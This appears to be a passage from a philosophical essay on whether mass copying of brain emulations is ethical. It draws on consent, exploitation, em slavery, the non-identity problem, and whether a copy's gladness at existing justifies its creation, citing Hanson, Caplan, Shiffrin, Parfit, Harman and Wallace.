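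G. A. Cohen objected that, by this reasoning, a justly convicted prisoner isn't forced to stay in prison. This seems to refute Nozick's account of what "forced" means, but his view is easier to defend as an account of when consent makes an act permissible. A patient who will die without an operation has no acceptable alternative to it, and we still think her consent makes the operation permissible. So a choice that is involuntary in Olsaretti's sense can still be valid consent.

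But the surgeon didn't give the patient her disease. Whoever pays for a copy creates a mind that needs hardware, and then offers the hardware in exchange for work. On Nozick's account, whether the copy consents voluntarily depends on whether that person had a right to do this. So the defender can't use the copies' daily consent to show that mass copying is legitimate, because we would first have to know whether making them on these terms was legitimate.

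### Deletion as a way out

According to *The Age of Em*, ems usually have a right to suicide. Some defenders of mass copying put great weight on this, since an em that can shut itself down painlessly never has to endure a life it finds unbearable. The right is worth having, and a stolen copy held by a torturer would desperately want it.

The option of painless deletion does much less to make the copy's work voluntary. People who give a robber their wallets because the alternative is a painless death don't do so voluntarily. The copy's choice to stay also tells us little about how good its life is. We can score the rest of that life on the scale used for the lawyer's posts, where 0 is neutral. If the copy could retire to a life worth 5 but stays at work, it presumably expects at least 5 from staying. If its only alternative is deletion, staying shows only that it expects at least 0. If it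 also dreads deletion as much as it would dread a life at −3, it may keep working at −2.

The defender may reply that a copy that quits and is deleted after a good year is still a year better off than if nobody had made it. That is a fair assessment of the whole bargain, but being deleted is different from never having existed. Thomas Nagel argued in 1970 that death is bad because it deprives someone of the life they would otherwise have had. There was nobody to deprive before the copying, but a year later the copy has clients, friends and plans that it would lose if deleted. An employer cannot excuse whatever happens to the copy afterwards by pointing out that it might never have existed.

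The spur has less to lose, because most of what it cares about continues through the original. Hanson's view that the em is only choosing what to forget is most plausible here, but it fits badly with his forecast for long-lived workers. In *Ems Like Alters?*, he recalls predicting that copies of an expensively trained em would be evicted from their hardware when the training went out of date. "When life is cheap, death is cheap as well," he wrote, and he expects ems to adopt whatever attitude to ending lives makes their clans productive. If so, an em's calm about deletion would be weak evidence of how much it loses.

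### Exploitation that benefits both sides

One person can exploit another by taking unfair advantage of her, even if she consents and ends up better off. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer defended this ordinary view in *Exploitation* (1996). For example, a tow-truck driver who charges a stranded motorist ten times the usual rate has overcharged her, even if she is glad to pay.

To say that she has been overcharged, we need a fair price, and Wertheimer used the price that a competitive market would produce. Suppose a copy of an em costs 20 a year to run, and one firm owns all the hardware. The firm might pay the copy 21 for work worth 100 and keep the other 79. Wertheimer would call that exploitation. If thousands of rival firms and unlimited copies then enter the market, until the price of the work drops to 21, the copy earns the same as before, but on Wertheimer's test nobody exploits it.

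So anyone who objects to subsistence wages as such has to reject the market standard, perhaps by arguing that whoever makes a person owes that person more than the going rate. Wertheimer also separates whether a bargain is wrong from whether the state should forbid it. A ban on wages of 21 a year might leave the copy with no job and no hardware, and so fail to protect it.

### Would ems be free to leave?

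The argument so far assumes that the copy may quit, but Caplan thinks most copies couldn't. In his last exchange with Hanson, he predicted that a large majority of ems would be "effectively slaves". He argued that most people wouldn't see ems as human, so the law wouldn't treat them as human either. Humans would decide, purely out of self-interest, which brains to copy and what the copies woke up to. He expected them to pick docile people, which would make rebellion unlikely.

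Caplan's (2016) most original argument is that copying would let slave-owners learn what each slave can do. He thinks slave-owners have often mixed threats with rewards because they didn't know this. An owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill 90% of his workforce. With copying, an owner could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, see what they achieved, and threaten to torture any later copy that fell short of that standard.

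This works for tasks that stay the same. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, doubted that many tasks would. He also pointed out that a human owner who checked once a day would leave ordinary em workers alone for three or four of their own years, about as long as the longest sea voyages of past centuries. The owner would need em supervisors, and McCluskey expected those to sympathise with the workers. Caplan can answer that the supervisors would be under threat too, but someone would then have to watch the supervisors.

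In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson claims only that we have no good reason to expect most ems to be slaves. Since Caplan had dismissed evidence from employees who can quit, Hanson turned to the literature on slavery. He found that owners used close control and frequent pain for rowing galleys, mining silver and picking cotton. Domestic slaves, and slaves whose work needed judgement, more often had some discretion and could earn their own money, which a few used to buy their freedom. This is much better evidence than the evidence from employees, because slaves couldn't quit. If most em jobs are complex, it counts against an em economy run on terror. But it doesn't show that ems would be free, since people with this discretion and income were still slaves.

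Hanson also offered history as reassurance, writing that slaves made up about 10% of the population of the American South. Bradley Hansen (2016) corrected him in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, noting that the share ranged from at least 25% in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina. Hanson had also wondered whether Southern owners failed to turn slaves into free debtors because credit markets worked badly. Hansen replied that historians have found well-developed credit markets, which helped people buy slaves. That leaves the explanation Hanson thought more likely, that full control was especially productive on plantations. Slavery lasted where it was profitable, and Hanson's optimism about ems depends on their work being unlike plantation work.

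In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson argues that because the first scans are destructive, the first founders must either expect decent treatment or die against their will. This is a good reason to think the first ems would start out free, but it gives little reason to think their millionth copies would be. Hanson concedes that if slavery were legal, copies of a single productive slave could fill every slave job.

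The other argument is that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. An owner's profit is the difference between what a worker could earn and its running costs. At the top of Hanson's range of wages, that is three-quarters of the worker's earnings. But if wages are only 0.1% above running costs, a monitoring system that costs that 0.1% would use up the whole profit, as a reader of Hanson's post observed. Slavery is therefore least profitable when wages are closest to subsistence, which is also when a free em has the least saved to live on while it looks for other work. Hanson answers that a poor em can run more slowly and stay free. This would let it wait longer for a better offer, but its training would go out of date in the meantime.

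## Creating someone who could not be asked

Suppose instead that the copy is a new person, whom nobody could have asked beforehand. Children can't be asked before they are created either, and philosophers have long argued about whether this matters, and whether parents can wrong a child by creating it if its life is worth living.

### Gold from the sky

In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), the philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that having children needs a special justification. In her view, a rescuer may break an unconscious woman's arm if that is the only way to save her from drowning, but nobody may break an unconscious woman's arm to give her a superb memory or twenty extra points of IQ. Shiffrin calls these "pure benefits" because they improve a life without removing or preventing any harm. Even if a better memory is worth a broken arm,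 only the woman herself may make that choice.

Singh (2018), in *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*, retells Shiffrin's main example. A rich man called Wealthy wants to share his fortune with the people of a nearby island, who don't need the money. He can only do so by flying over and dropping a hundred cubes of gold, and he takes care not to hit anyone. Most of the islanders are surprised and pleased, but one cube breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky. Unlucky may be better off overall, but Wealthy put him in danger without asking him and without saving him from any harm.

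Shiffrin thinks parents do something similar. Conceiving a child doesn't rescue it from anything, because a child who is never conceived can't suffer. The child will have pleasures and friendships, but also illness, grief and death. She thinks parents may still have children if they commit themselves to sharing or easing the burdens they impose. Singh doubts that later compensation can make a harmful act permissible, and he takes her argument closer to anti-natalism, the view that it is almost always wrong to create people.

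An em may be spared illness and, if Hanson is right, need not suffer pain. But unlike a newborn, it starts life with something to miss. The lawyer's copy wakes up in love with a spouse who is married to the original lawyer.

### Guessing at the copy's answer

Most parents would probably say that their child would have agreed to be born, if asked. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, and doctors rely on it when they operate on an unconscious stranger. According to Singh, the doctor can ask either what this patient would accept, given her own aims, or what any reasonable person would accept. Prospective parents can't consult the aims of a child who doesn't exist. They also can't reliably predict those aims from their own genes and income, since siblings often want very different things.

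A copier is much better placed than a parent to judge what the new person would agree to. The copy will wake up with the original's tastes, plans and tolerance for boredom, so the copier can ask the original whether she would take the job, provided she answers as someone who might have to do it. Shiffrin distrusts hypothetical consent to birth partly because it ignores the particular person who will bear the burdens, an objection that holds for almost every child but hardly applies to a copy.

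Her other reasons still apply. Nobody suffers if the copy is never made, creating it may lead to severe harms, and it has no easy way out of its situation unless deletion counts as one. Singh imagines a Wealthy who knows the islanders so well that he is almost certain they would accept the risk. Singh thinks this might reduce what Wealthy owes Unlucky without making the drop permissible. Many people would excuse this Wealthy entirely, because he cannot reach the islanders to ask. The copier loses that excuse once the copy wakes up, because she can then ask it about everything except its creation.

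The alternative is to ask what any reasonable person would accept. Governments make children go to school and tax cigarettes on roughly this basis. Singh replies that the convincing examples all prevent harm, such as lung disease or a life without education. He then considers a case where the act prevents no harm. A tour group is asleep on a train when the guide sees a magnificent sunset that will be gone before he can wake everyone, so he presses a button that sends a mild electric current through every seat. Singh argues that such an act seems acceptable only when the harm is trivial, and that the harms of a whole life are too serious to qualify.

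Pruss (2026), in *Antinatalism and proxy consent*, suggests that parents can consent to a child's creation on its behalf, as they consent to its medical treatment. The lawyer knows her copy's mind better than any parent knows a baby's, but if she agreed to the copying for a fee, she would not meet the standard for a medical proxy.

Singh reports two further replies, which work less well for copiers than for parents. Rivka Weinberg argues that parents may decide for their children because children have no right to be consulted. But the copy of a contract lawyer is a competent adult from its first second. David DeGrazia says that parents usually expose a child to harm rather than imposing it, and indeed no parent decides whether a child will be unlucky in love. But an employer who drafts the copy's contract does decide its hours, debt and pay.

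Magnusson (2026), in *On the Consent-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, reviews the main replies to Shiffrin and finds all of them less persuasive than they first appear. He may be right about each one. Still, most people are more confident that ordinary parents do nothing wrong by having children than they are in any principle drawn from cases about broken arms, and this is a fair reason to doubt the strict version of Shiffrin's principle. This doubt helps the copier only to the extent that copying resembles ordinary parenthood.

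### Would the copy otherwise have existed?

An employer can answer that the copy has no grounds for complaining about its terms, because it would not exist on any others.

The answer relies on the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains it using Gregory Kavka's remark that everyone's existence is "precarious". If your parents had waited a few months to conceive so they could give their child a better start, a different child would have had that start, and you would not exist. Yet many of us believe that an act can't be bad unless it is bad for someone. If your life is worth living, it is hard to say who your parents' decision not to wait was bad for.

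Applied to a copy, the full argument is that making it was not wrong, because its life is worth living and so it is no worse off than it would otherwise have been. The argument assumes that an act harms someone only if it leaves them worse off, that an act that harms nobody wrongs nobody, and that an act that wrongs nobody is not wrong.

Shiffrin rejects the claim about harm. She counts a broken arm as a harm even when the person gains overall, and it would be odd to tell the rescued woman that nobody had harmed her. Harman (2004) takes a similar view in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* She argues that an act can harm someone by causing them pain or an early death, even if they would not otherwise have existed. In her view, the good things in that person's life don't justify the harm if the agent could have produced similar goods without it. So an employer who could have made a different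 copy for a better post would still have to justify making one for the worse post.

Copies also fit the argument less neatly than children do. A child conceived next year comes from a different egg and sperm. But suppose a firm is going to copy the lawyer at noon and can pay the copy either 21 a year or 60. The same state goes into the same machine either way, so it is natural to say that the copy who gets 21 could have had 60 if the firm had been willing to pay it. If the firm can afford 60, "you would not otherwise have existed" means only "we would not otherwise have made you". The firm has a better excuse in a fully competitive market, where it can't afford 60.

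Velleman argues in *Persons in Prospect* that we could neither harm nor benefit future people even if the same people would exist whatever we did. His version of the problem relies on controversial assumptions about what makes someone the same person over time, and those assumptions are the ones in dispute for copies.

### The slave child

Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals* is about how easily different people might have existed instead of us. His best-known example is a couple who create a child for money. In Kazez's (2010) retelling in *The Ethics of Procreation*, they want a $50,000 yacht, and for that sum they agree to create a slave for an evil man, knowing that they can't back out once they have signed. The man takes possession of the child when he is born. He turns out to be a fairly enlightened master, and the child grows up to have a life worth living, as he would insist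 if anyone asked. He does not wish that he had never been born.

It matters that the contract is irrevocable. If the couple could have changed their minds after the birth, handing the boy over would have left him worse off than keeping him, which would explain why it was wrong. But they were bound before he existed, and they would not have had him without the money. Signing the contract therefore did not leave him worse off, yet most people still think the couple did something terrible.

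An em who sells an employer a copy of herself is in much the same position as this couple. She takes a fee, the terms are settled before the copy wakes up, and the copy's life is worth living. The cases are most alike if Caplan is right that most copies would be slaves. A free copy on a subsistence wage is better off than the boy in one important way, because nobody owns it, so Kavka's example does not directly show that its employer does wrong. But an employer whose only defence is that the copy is no worse off and has a life worth living must accept the same defence from the couple.

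The employer may not be able to rely on the plea for long. The couple could do nothing for the boy once they had signed, but an employer can usually improve a copy's terms after it wakes up. If the employer could raise the copy's pay next year and does not, the copy can compare its life with a better one it could have had.

James Woodward argued in 1986 that an act can wrong someone without leaving them worse off. In one of his examples, an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes. The refusal saves his life but still violates his rights. Similarly, the couple may have violated the boy's right to freedom even though he gained overall. Archard (2004), in *Wrongful Life*, explains how an act can violate a right before its holder exists. Someone violates a child's right by denying her what it protects, or by knowingly and avoidably putting her where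 she can't enjoy it, which includes creating her there.

On this view, the answer depends on which rights a copy has. Few people would deny it a right not to be owned. A right to earn more than its running costs is harder to defend, because for most of history parents could promise their children little more than subsistence, and it seems harsh to say that they all violated their children's rights.

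Kavka's own answer is that the couple misused their power to create, however the boy's life turned out. Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means. Kavka extended this rule to creating people, so that nobody may bring a rational being into existence merely as a means to something else. The couple broke the extended rule because they made a child in order to have something to sell. It is hard to say when a creator is using someone "merely" as a means. Farmers have often had children partly to help with the harvest, and loved them as well. An overworked em who copies herself, and chooses a post she would be content to fill, seems no worse. A firm that orders ten thousand copies, and would cancel them all if each cost slightly more, is much closer to the couple.

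In David Boonin's main example, a woman called Wilma could take a pill for two months and then conceive a child who can see. Instead she conceives straight away, and her child, Pebbles, is blind. Replying to critics in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, Boonin (2019) restates his starting point: if Pebbles has a life worth living, and such a life is no worse than never existing, then Wilma has not left Pebbles worse off. He finds the other steps sound too, so he accepts the conclusion that other philosophers try to avoid, that Wilma did nothing wrong, and argues that it is less implausible than it seems. *Creating Human Beings*, a bioethics text, also holds that in at least some cases of this kind it is not wrong to create the person whose life will go worse.

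Boonin's answer is the copier's simplest defence, because it doesn't depend on consent or gratitude. But it is easier to accept about Wilma, who was only impatient, than about people who sell a child to buy a yacht. It also doesn't cover the lawyers who lose their livelihoods to the copies, because the copying does leave those lawyers worse off.

### People who might have existed

Häyry (2024), in *The Unthinkable Conclusion*, reports that Derek Parfit, who made the non-identity problem famous, thought creating someone with a life barely worth living could be wrong without being wrong for that person. Parfit thought that if one of two possible children will be born, the outcome is worse if it is the child who would have the worse life. The comparison is simple because one child is born either way.

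Copying changes how many people exist. Suppose a law would limit a clan to 1,000 copies with lives worth 50 each, and without it there would be a million copies with lives worth 1 each. Total welfare would be 50,000 with the law and 1,000,000 without it. Anyone who judges outcomes by total welfare and includes possible people should therefore oppose the law, even though every copy living under it would be far better off than any of the million.

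This choice lay behind the disagreement between Hanson and Hughes over possible people. Hughes denies that possible people have rights. He said that we should make the beings who will exist as happy as we can, but that we have no duty to create possible people. Hanson leaned towards counting them, and said that the poorest of all in dollar terms would be the uploads whom a limit on copying prevented from existing. When Hughes asked whether he was endorsing Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller and much happier one, Hanson said that it had never seemed repugnant to him.

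Hughes can still object to how an employer treats the copies that are made, because they are no longer merely possible. If Hanson is right, there is a moral reason to make the million copies, but that reason would be just as strong if the original had refused. It therefore cannot support a defence based on her consent.

### Copier and parent

People let parents create children without asking them, and a copier would want the same permission. She has a stronger claim to it than parents do in one respect, because she knows more about what the new mind will want, at least on the first day. This advantage shrinks as the copy changes. At the typical speed Hanson expects, a copy lives through ten years in under four calendar days, and by then it may want things that the original never wanted.

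Parents have authority over a baby because somebody has to make its decisions, and they lose that authority as the child grows up. A copy can make its own decisions from the start, so this reason doesn't give the copier authority over it. However, the copier can ask the copy at once whether it accepts its post, whereas parents wait years for a considered answer from their child.

People have children for bad reasons as well as good ones, and few would say that a child conceived to save a marriage is therefore a victim. Motives matter more when they will shape how the creator treats the new person. Hughes observed that once the law requires children to attend school instead of working in the fields, they change "from exploitable labor into luxury consumables", and people have less economic reason to have them. Parents kept having children anyway, mostly for reasons other than the children's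 wages. A firm that copies workers for profit would have no such reasons, and a generous firm would struggle to stay in business in a competitive market.

Parents and copiers differ most in the support they provide. Steinbock and McClamrock (1994), in *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, think that a child can rarely claim that its existence was an injury, but they argue that a principle of parental responsibility can make it wrong to have children in extremely bad conditions. The principle applies before the birth and concerns what the parents can provide. After the birth, parents must feed and house the child for years and can't charge it for this. The copier in Hanson's example may begin by lending the copy the price of its hardware, which is almost the opposite of the commitment Shiffrin asks for.

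A copier can reply that parents owe support because babies are helpless, while her copy is a trained lawyer. That is a good reason for a shorter period of support, but the copy, like a baby, owns nothing and will not survive long unless somebody provides for it.

Suppose the law made each copier set aside 400, which at 5% interest would pay the copy's running costs of 20 a year whether or not it worked. The copy could work for anyone, and the copier could not get the 400 back. Some people would still make copies on these terms, as people now have children on similar terms, but hardly anyone would do it for profit.

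### Power over the copy

Support would not be enough if somebody could still alter or erase the copy at will. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, treats this kind of power as a central problem with creating emulated minds. He starts from Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, under which one person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. An emulated mind may depend on whoever runs the machine for hardware, electricity and protection from tampering. Small children are about as dependent, but they grow out of it, whereas an emulated mind could stay dependent for its whole existence while having the mind of an adult. Airline passengers also depend on a pilot for their lives, but unlike the emulated mind, they agreed to this beforehand.

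Chomanski doesn't think the lack of consent settles the matter. He imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life. The genie will also put a device in the child's body that lets a man called Balthasar change its personality or kill it by remote control. Chomanski thinks accepting is clearly permissible if everyone in Balthasar's world always does what justice requires, and clearly wrong if the people there are selfish and enjoy cruelty. The child can't consent in either world, and the moral difference comes from what people can be expected to do with their power over it.

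Chomanski distrusts the obvious real-world safeguards, because the people who run them are no better than anyone else. Interest groups could capture a system for licensing people to make copies. He cites studies that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and he sees little solid evidence that ethics boards protect research subjects. He proposes letting emulations choose their protectors. Those who earn money could pay competing agencies to guard them and switch if the service was poor, or move between jurisdictions that wanted their taxes. He admits that jurisdictions might also compete to attract research by defining abuse more narrowly.

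The proposal relies on customers with money to spend. A copy that earns 21 a year and costs 20 to run has 1 left for protection, and one in debt may have nothing, so the poorest copies would get the least protection. A clan of a million copies could pool payments of 1 each and afford a very good agency, but a copy that needed protection from its own clan would have to pay alone.

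## Whether being glad to exist justifies having been created

A poorly paid copy may still be glad that somebody made it. In his debate with Hughes, Hanson appealed to this gladness to explain why he thinks it good to create beings whose lives are worth living. He said he appreciates that other people created him and thinks they did "a good thing worthy of praise". Most of us could say the same about our parents, and it seems natural to expect copies to say it about whoever made them.

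The copies' approval, premise 3 of the argument from consent, comes too late to give permission. But people sometimes change the moral standing of what others have done to them by approving of it afterwards, so a defender of mass copying may hope that the copies' gladness justifies their creation.

### Four attitudes

Suppose a copy of the contract lawyer is nine months into a lawsuit. Its days are dreary, but it badly wants to see the verdict, so it wants to go on living even though it isn't satisfied with its life. Velleman points out in *Persons in Prospect* that someone who has begun an important project can have a good reason to live until it is finished, but no reason to be glad that he was born. If he had never existed, there would have been no project to leave unfinished.

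A second copy is satisfied with its life and likes its work and friends. Then it learns that the firm made room for it by deleting another em, the original's closest friend, whom the copy remembers with love. It still enjoys its days, but it would rather the firm had never made it.

Pirates steal a third copy and start running it, and the police rescue it within the hour. It then has a long and happy life, which it would not have had without the theft. The copy is glad to exist but thinks the pirates acted abominably.

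The defence needs a fourth attitude, the judgment that the creator acted rightly. Hanson moves from the third attitude to the fourth in a single sentence. We can easily miss this move when we think of parents, because most parents wanted a child and meant to be good to it. A firm that makes a copy to fill a vacancy may benefit the copy just as much, but we don't usually praise people for good they weren't trying to do.

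Being glad to have been created is also a weaker attitude than it sounds. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace proposes a test for affirming your life in *The View from Here* (2013), which Thomas Nagel reviewed in the London Review of Books. You affirm your life if, on balance, you would rather have lived it, with the events it contained, than never have lived at all. Wallace concedes that this is a very low standard. A copy could meet it while disliking its job, its pay and its employer.

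### From "I'll be glad" to "I should"

Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, describes a girl of fourteen who chooses to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives her son a bad start that affects him all his life, although his life is worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. Parfit thinks it would have been better if she had waited. He accepts that it would therefore have been better if a different child had been born instead of her son, and says he could accept this even if he were the son. But neither the mother nor the son has to wish this had happened. If she loves her son, it is not irrational for her to have no regrets.

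So people can be reasonably glad of a decision that somebody should have made differently. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, tries to explain how. She begins with a piece of ordinary reasoning. One evening she was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a movie:

1. If I stay in and write tonight, tomorrow I will be pleased that I did.
2. So I ought to stay in and write.

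That seems sensible. But the girl of fourteen can reason in the same way. If she conceives now, she will love her child and be glad she had him, so she should conceive now. This is plainly bad reasoning, although her later gladness would be neither foolish nor misinformed. (Harman sets aside cases where it would be, such as a drug that makes people happy with terrible choices.)

Harman thinks both arguments rely on a hidden premise, which she calls Reflection for Desires. According to this premise, if you can reasonably predict that you will later reasonably prefer something, and that you won't by then be worse informed or a worse judge of value, you should prefer it now. A similar rule for beliefs is plausible, because a belief is correct if it is true, and the truth about a past event doesn't change. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change, because it depends partly on whom we love.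 The mother can reasonably prefer the history that contains her son because she loves him. Before she conceives, she doesn't love him, and the prospect of loving him doesn't give her the same reason in advance.

A simpler diagnosis seems to be that the girl will be glad whatever she does. If she waits, she will love the later child and be glad that she waited. Harman agrees that this shows something is wrong but thinks it doesn't explain what. When we expect to be glad either way, we usually conclude that both choices are fine, but in the girl's case they aren't both fine.

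A person shouldn't simply pick whichever choice would make her gladder. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is only just making ends meet. A fifth child would leave Mary and the other four considerably worse off. But Mary would love the child so much that she couldn't bear the thought of it not existing, whereas if she stopped at four, she would be only mildly pleased that she had been prudent.

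An employer who argues "if we make this copy, it will be glad, so we should make it" needs an even stronger premise than the girl does. If the copy is a new person, the employer is relying on somebody else's future preference. That preference comes from the copy's attachment to its own existence, and Harman lists love and attachment among the things that stop later gladness from being a good reason to think a choice was right. She still thinks the reasoning about her paper was good, because what made working the better choice would also make her glad of it. An employer could reason equally well about moving an existing copy to a more interesting post.

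Copying poses one difficulty for Harman's explanation. The girl can't love her son in advance because she doesn't know who he will be. As Velleman says, she could choose to create a child, but not to create *him*. The lawyer knows what sort of mind will wake up and may already be fond of it, so she could have a reason to want the copy to exist that no parent has before conception. But people who love someone usually want that person to have a good life, which gives her an equally strong reason to hold out for better terms. The firm that pays for the copy has no such attachment.

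Hanson's remark about gratitude resembles an argument about abortion that R. M. Hare published in 1975. Hare argued from the golden rule that since we are glad nobody aborted us, we should in general not abort others. Harman replies that the golden rule applies only to beings who already have moral status, and cannot show that we should create more such beings. If she is right, a person who is glad to have been created can use the golden rule to decide how to treat existing copies, but not whether to make another.

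Hanson would reject that restriction, because he thinks creatures who might exist should count. In that case, his reason for making copies is that they would have good lives, whether or not they are grateful. He would presumably still think it good to create a copy that had a very good life but was never grateful for it.

### What had to happen first

Few of us would exist if history had gone much better. A person's great-grandparents may have met in a refugee camp, and never would have without the war that drove them there. If being glad to exist justified whatever led to one's existence, that person's being glad to exist would help to justify the war.

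Wallace accepts much of this argument. He thinks that when we affirm something unconditionally, such as a person we love or a project that gives our life meaning, we are committed to affirming whatever was necessary for it. He calls this the "affirmation dynamic". Other kinds of gladness carry no such commitment. A father can celebrate the firefighter who saved his children and still wish that his own carelessness had not started the fire. But we affirm our children unconditionally, and Wallace concludes that, for all we know, this commits us to affirming some of the worst events in history. Nagel finds this extravagant. He suggests a "statute of limitations" on how far back our affirmation reaches, so that we can take most of the past as given.

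Even Wallace does not think that affirming something justifies it. Suppose a friend breaks his promise to drive you to the airport, you miss your flight, and the plane crashes with no survivors. You can't wish he had kept his promise, even though he should have. Another review of *The View from Here*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes Wallace's remark that we may be "unable to regret actions of ours that were unjustifiable at the time". If the copy that the pirates stole loves its life enough, it may likewise be unable to regret the theft.

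A person's gladness can count for more when nobody else has a complaint. Wallace compares the young mother with Bernard Williams's imagined painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who deserts his wife and children, sails to the South Seas and produces the work that gives his life its meaning. Williams thought this success justified the desertion in the painter's own eyes. Wallace thinks the painter should be deeply ambivalent, because his family still exist and he still wronged them. The young mother's case is different because the person with the strongest claim against her is her child, who would much rather have lived than not. So neither mother nor child has a reason to go on wishing that the mother had decided differently.

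A copy that is glad to exist is like the girl's child, but the lawyers it put out of work are more like the painter's family, and the copy's gladness doesn't resolve their complaint.

This means an employer need not regret what it did to the copies, but regret concerns the past. Wallace (2016), in *Précis of The View from Here*, describes his subject as our attitudes to things we can no longer affect, and an employer about to order another batch can still affect it. For that batch, the employer is in the same position as the girl before she conceived. Wallace holds that people may be glad of their own disability, because it shaped a life they value, and without inconsistency choose that their children not have it. Similarly, a copy could be glad of its own life at subsistence and refuse to create another like it.

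### Withdrawing the complaint

The best defence of retrospective endorsement claims less for it. Perhaps the copy's approval doesn't make the copying a good thing to have done, but does remove any complaint the copy had:

1. If making the copy wronged it, it did so by violating one of the copy's rights.
2. A competent adult who knows the facts can waive her own rights.
3. A copy that is glad to exist waives any right that its creation violated.
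4. So a glad copy has no complaint about having been made.

Parfit discusses a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother was fourteen when he was born. He admitted that his childhood had been hard, but he was now glad to be alive, and he was outraged by the idea that the world would have been better without him. Parfit says that the politician was implying something close to this, and was right that it would have been better if the man's mother had waited. But he doesn't think a right to a better start can explain why, because the man could say "I waive this right". The objection to what his mother did must therefore be that she could have given some other child a better start.

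Parfit compares the waiver to a marriage proposal. If he has a right to privacy and asks you to marry him, you don't violate that right by accepting. But Parfit asks before you accept, whereas the man wrote to *The Times* decades after his mother acted.

Later approval can sometimes take the place of prior permission. If an agent buys a house for a client without authority, the client can ratify the purchase afterwards, and the law will generally treat it as though she had authorised it from the start. Gerald Dworkin (not the Dworkin who discussed Margo) wrote in 1972 of "future-oriented consent". Parents who make a reluctant child go to school are betting that she will come to welcome it, and if she does, we don't think they merely escaped blame for wronging her.

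It is less clear that anyone can ratify her own creation. In *Kelner v Baxter* (1866), promoters bought wine for a hotel company they had not yet formed. Once formed, the company tried to adopt the contract, but the English court held that it could not, because nobody can act as agent for a company that does not yet exist. The promoters had to pay for the wine themselves. A copy who is a new person is in the company's position. Some countries have since changed this rule by statute, so it can hardly settle the moral question, but it shows that ratifying a purchase is a poor precedent for ratifying one's own existence.

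School differs from creation in another way. Children who miss school also grow up, and many of them regret missing it, so parents can compare the adult who would thank them with the adult who would reproach them. Harman considers a principle of this kind, that you should do something if you would be glad to have done it and would regret not having done it. She leaves open whether the principle is true, but even if it is, a copy's attitudes can't satisfy the second condition, because a copy that is never made can't regret anything.

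Velleman would reject step 3. He thinks a child can reasonably tell his mother, "I'm glad that I was born, but you were wrong". The two judgments concern the same birth under different descriptions. The mother may regret having had *a child at fourteen* and be thankful for *this boy*, whom she held as a baby. Her son can likewise think that no child should have such a start and still be attached to the only life he has. Velleman adds that someone born into bad circumstances may resent that this attachment forces him to be thankful for those circumstances. Velleman is inclined to think it cruel to treat such thankfulness as settling whether the life was worth living.

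Velleman argues that the son can have a complaint even if he is no worse off for having been born, because his mother showed too little regard for human life in general and he is the person affected. Similarly, if officials skip an expensive safety measure and the resulting accident kills a man who was about to die of an illness anyway, they wrong him even though he may have lost almost nothing. The charge of disregard applies more to a firm that orders ten thousand copies without caring how any of them fares than to a girl of fourteen. Velleman also says that we must have the children to whom we can give the best start, which would mean that a great many ordinary parents acted wrongly. We can reject that demand and still agree that someone can be glad to exist and have a complaint about being created.

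A copy might explicitly waive its complaint, and as a trained lawyer it would know what it was doing. The defence then works for that copy. But nobody can waive a right for someone else, so if 999,000 of a million copies waive theirs, a thousand complaints remain. Parfit says something similar about a policy he calls Depletion, under which we use up resources and people centuries later have a much lower quality of life than the people who would otherwise have lived. Some of these later people might be glad to be alive and waive their rights, like the man who wrote to *The Times*, but we can't assume that they all would.

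### Two policies, both approved

Suppose every copy is glad to exist and waives all claims. Planners must choose between policy A, which makes ten copies with a welfare of 50 each, and policy B, which makes a thousand copies with a welfare of 1 each. Whichever policy they choose, all the copies it creates will approve of having been made, so the planners can't use that approval to decide between the policies.

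If they instead favor a thousand grateful copies over ten because there are more of them, they should also prefer policy C, which makes ten thousand copies with lives barely worth living.

| Policy | Copies | Welfare of each | Total welfare | Copies glad to exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50 | 500 | 10 (100%) |
| B | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 (100%) |
| C | 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 (100%) |

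C has the most grateful copies but the least welfare, both in total and per copy. Even someone who cares only about total welfare, and therefore prefers B to A, would put C last. Judging the plans by the number of grateful copies gives the planners credit for every extra copy that is glad to exist, however little it has to be glad about.

The planners should be wary of adding up how strongly the copies feel, because Mary would feel most strongly about the choice she should not make. They would also need a reason to think that the outcome with the largest sum of gladness is the best one, and the copies' gladness doesn't provide one.

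The planners could instead ask the copies whether they would rather have had the other policy. Suppose that the ten copies made under A would also be the first ten made under B. If the planners choose A, all ten prefer it, so A wins by ten votes to none. If they choose B, those ten would rather have had A, which would have given each of them 49 more, but the other 990 prefer B because they would not exist under A. B then wins by 990 votes to ten. The result depends on who exists to vote, which the planners decided when they chose the policy. The ten who lose under B also have an ordinary complaint, because they would have existed either way and the planners made them worse off.

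Parfit thought there is a moral reason to avoid Depletion even if nobody who lives after it would regret it. He held that if either of two children could be born, it is worse if the one with the worse life is born, and he extended this to any two groups of the same size. He called this principle Q. Under Q, the planners should prefer ten copies at 50 to ten different copies at 1, although both groups would be equally unanimous. Q can't rank A and B, because their numbers differ. Parfit thought we need a wider theory for such cases, which he called Theory X, and admitted he had not found it.

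Chris Belshaw did not accept even Q. In a letter printed with Nagel's review, he argued that we have reason to prevent a disability in any given child, but not to choose the better off of two possible children when both would have lives worth living. If he is right, the planners may choose either group of ten. He and Parfit disagree about how to compare possible lives, and asking the people who end up existing would not settle that disagreement.

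### The copies nobody makes

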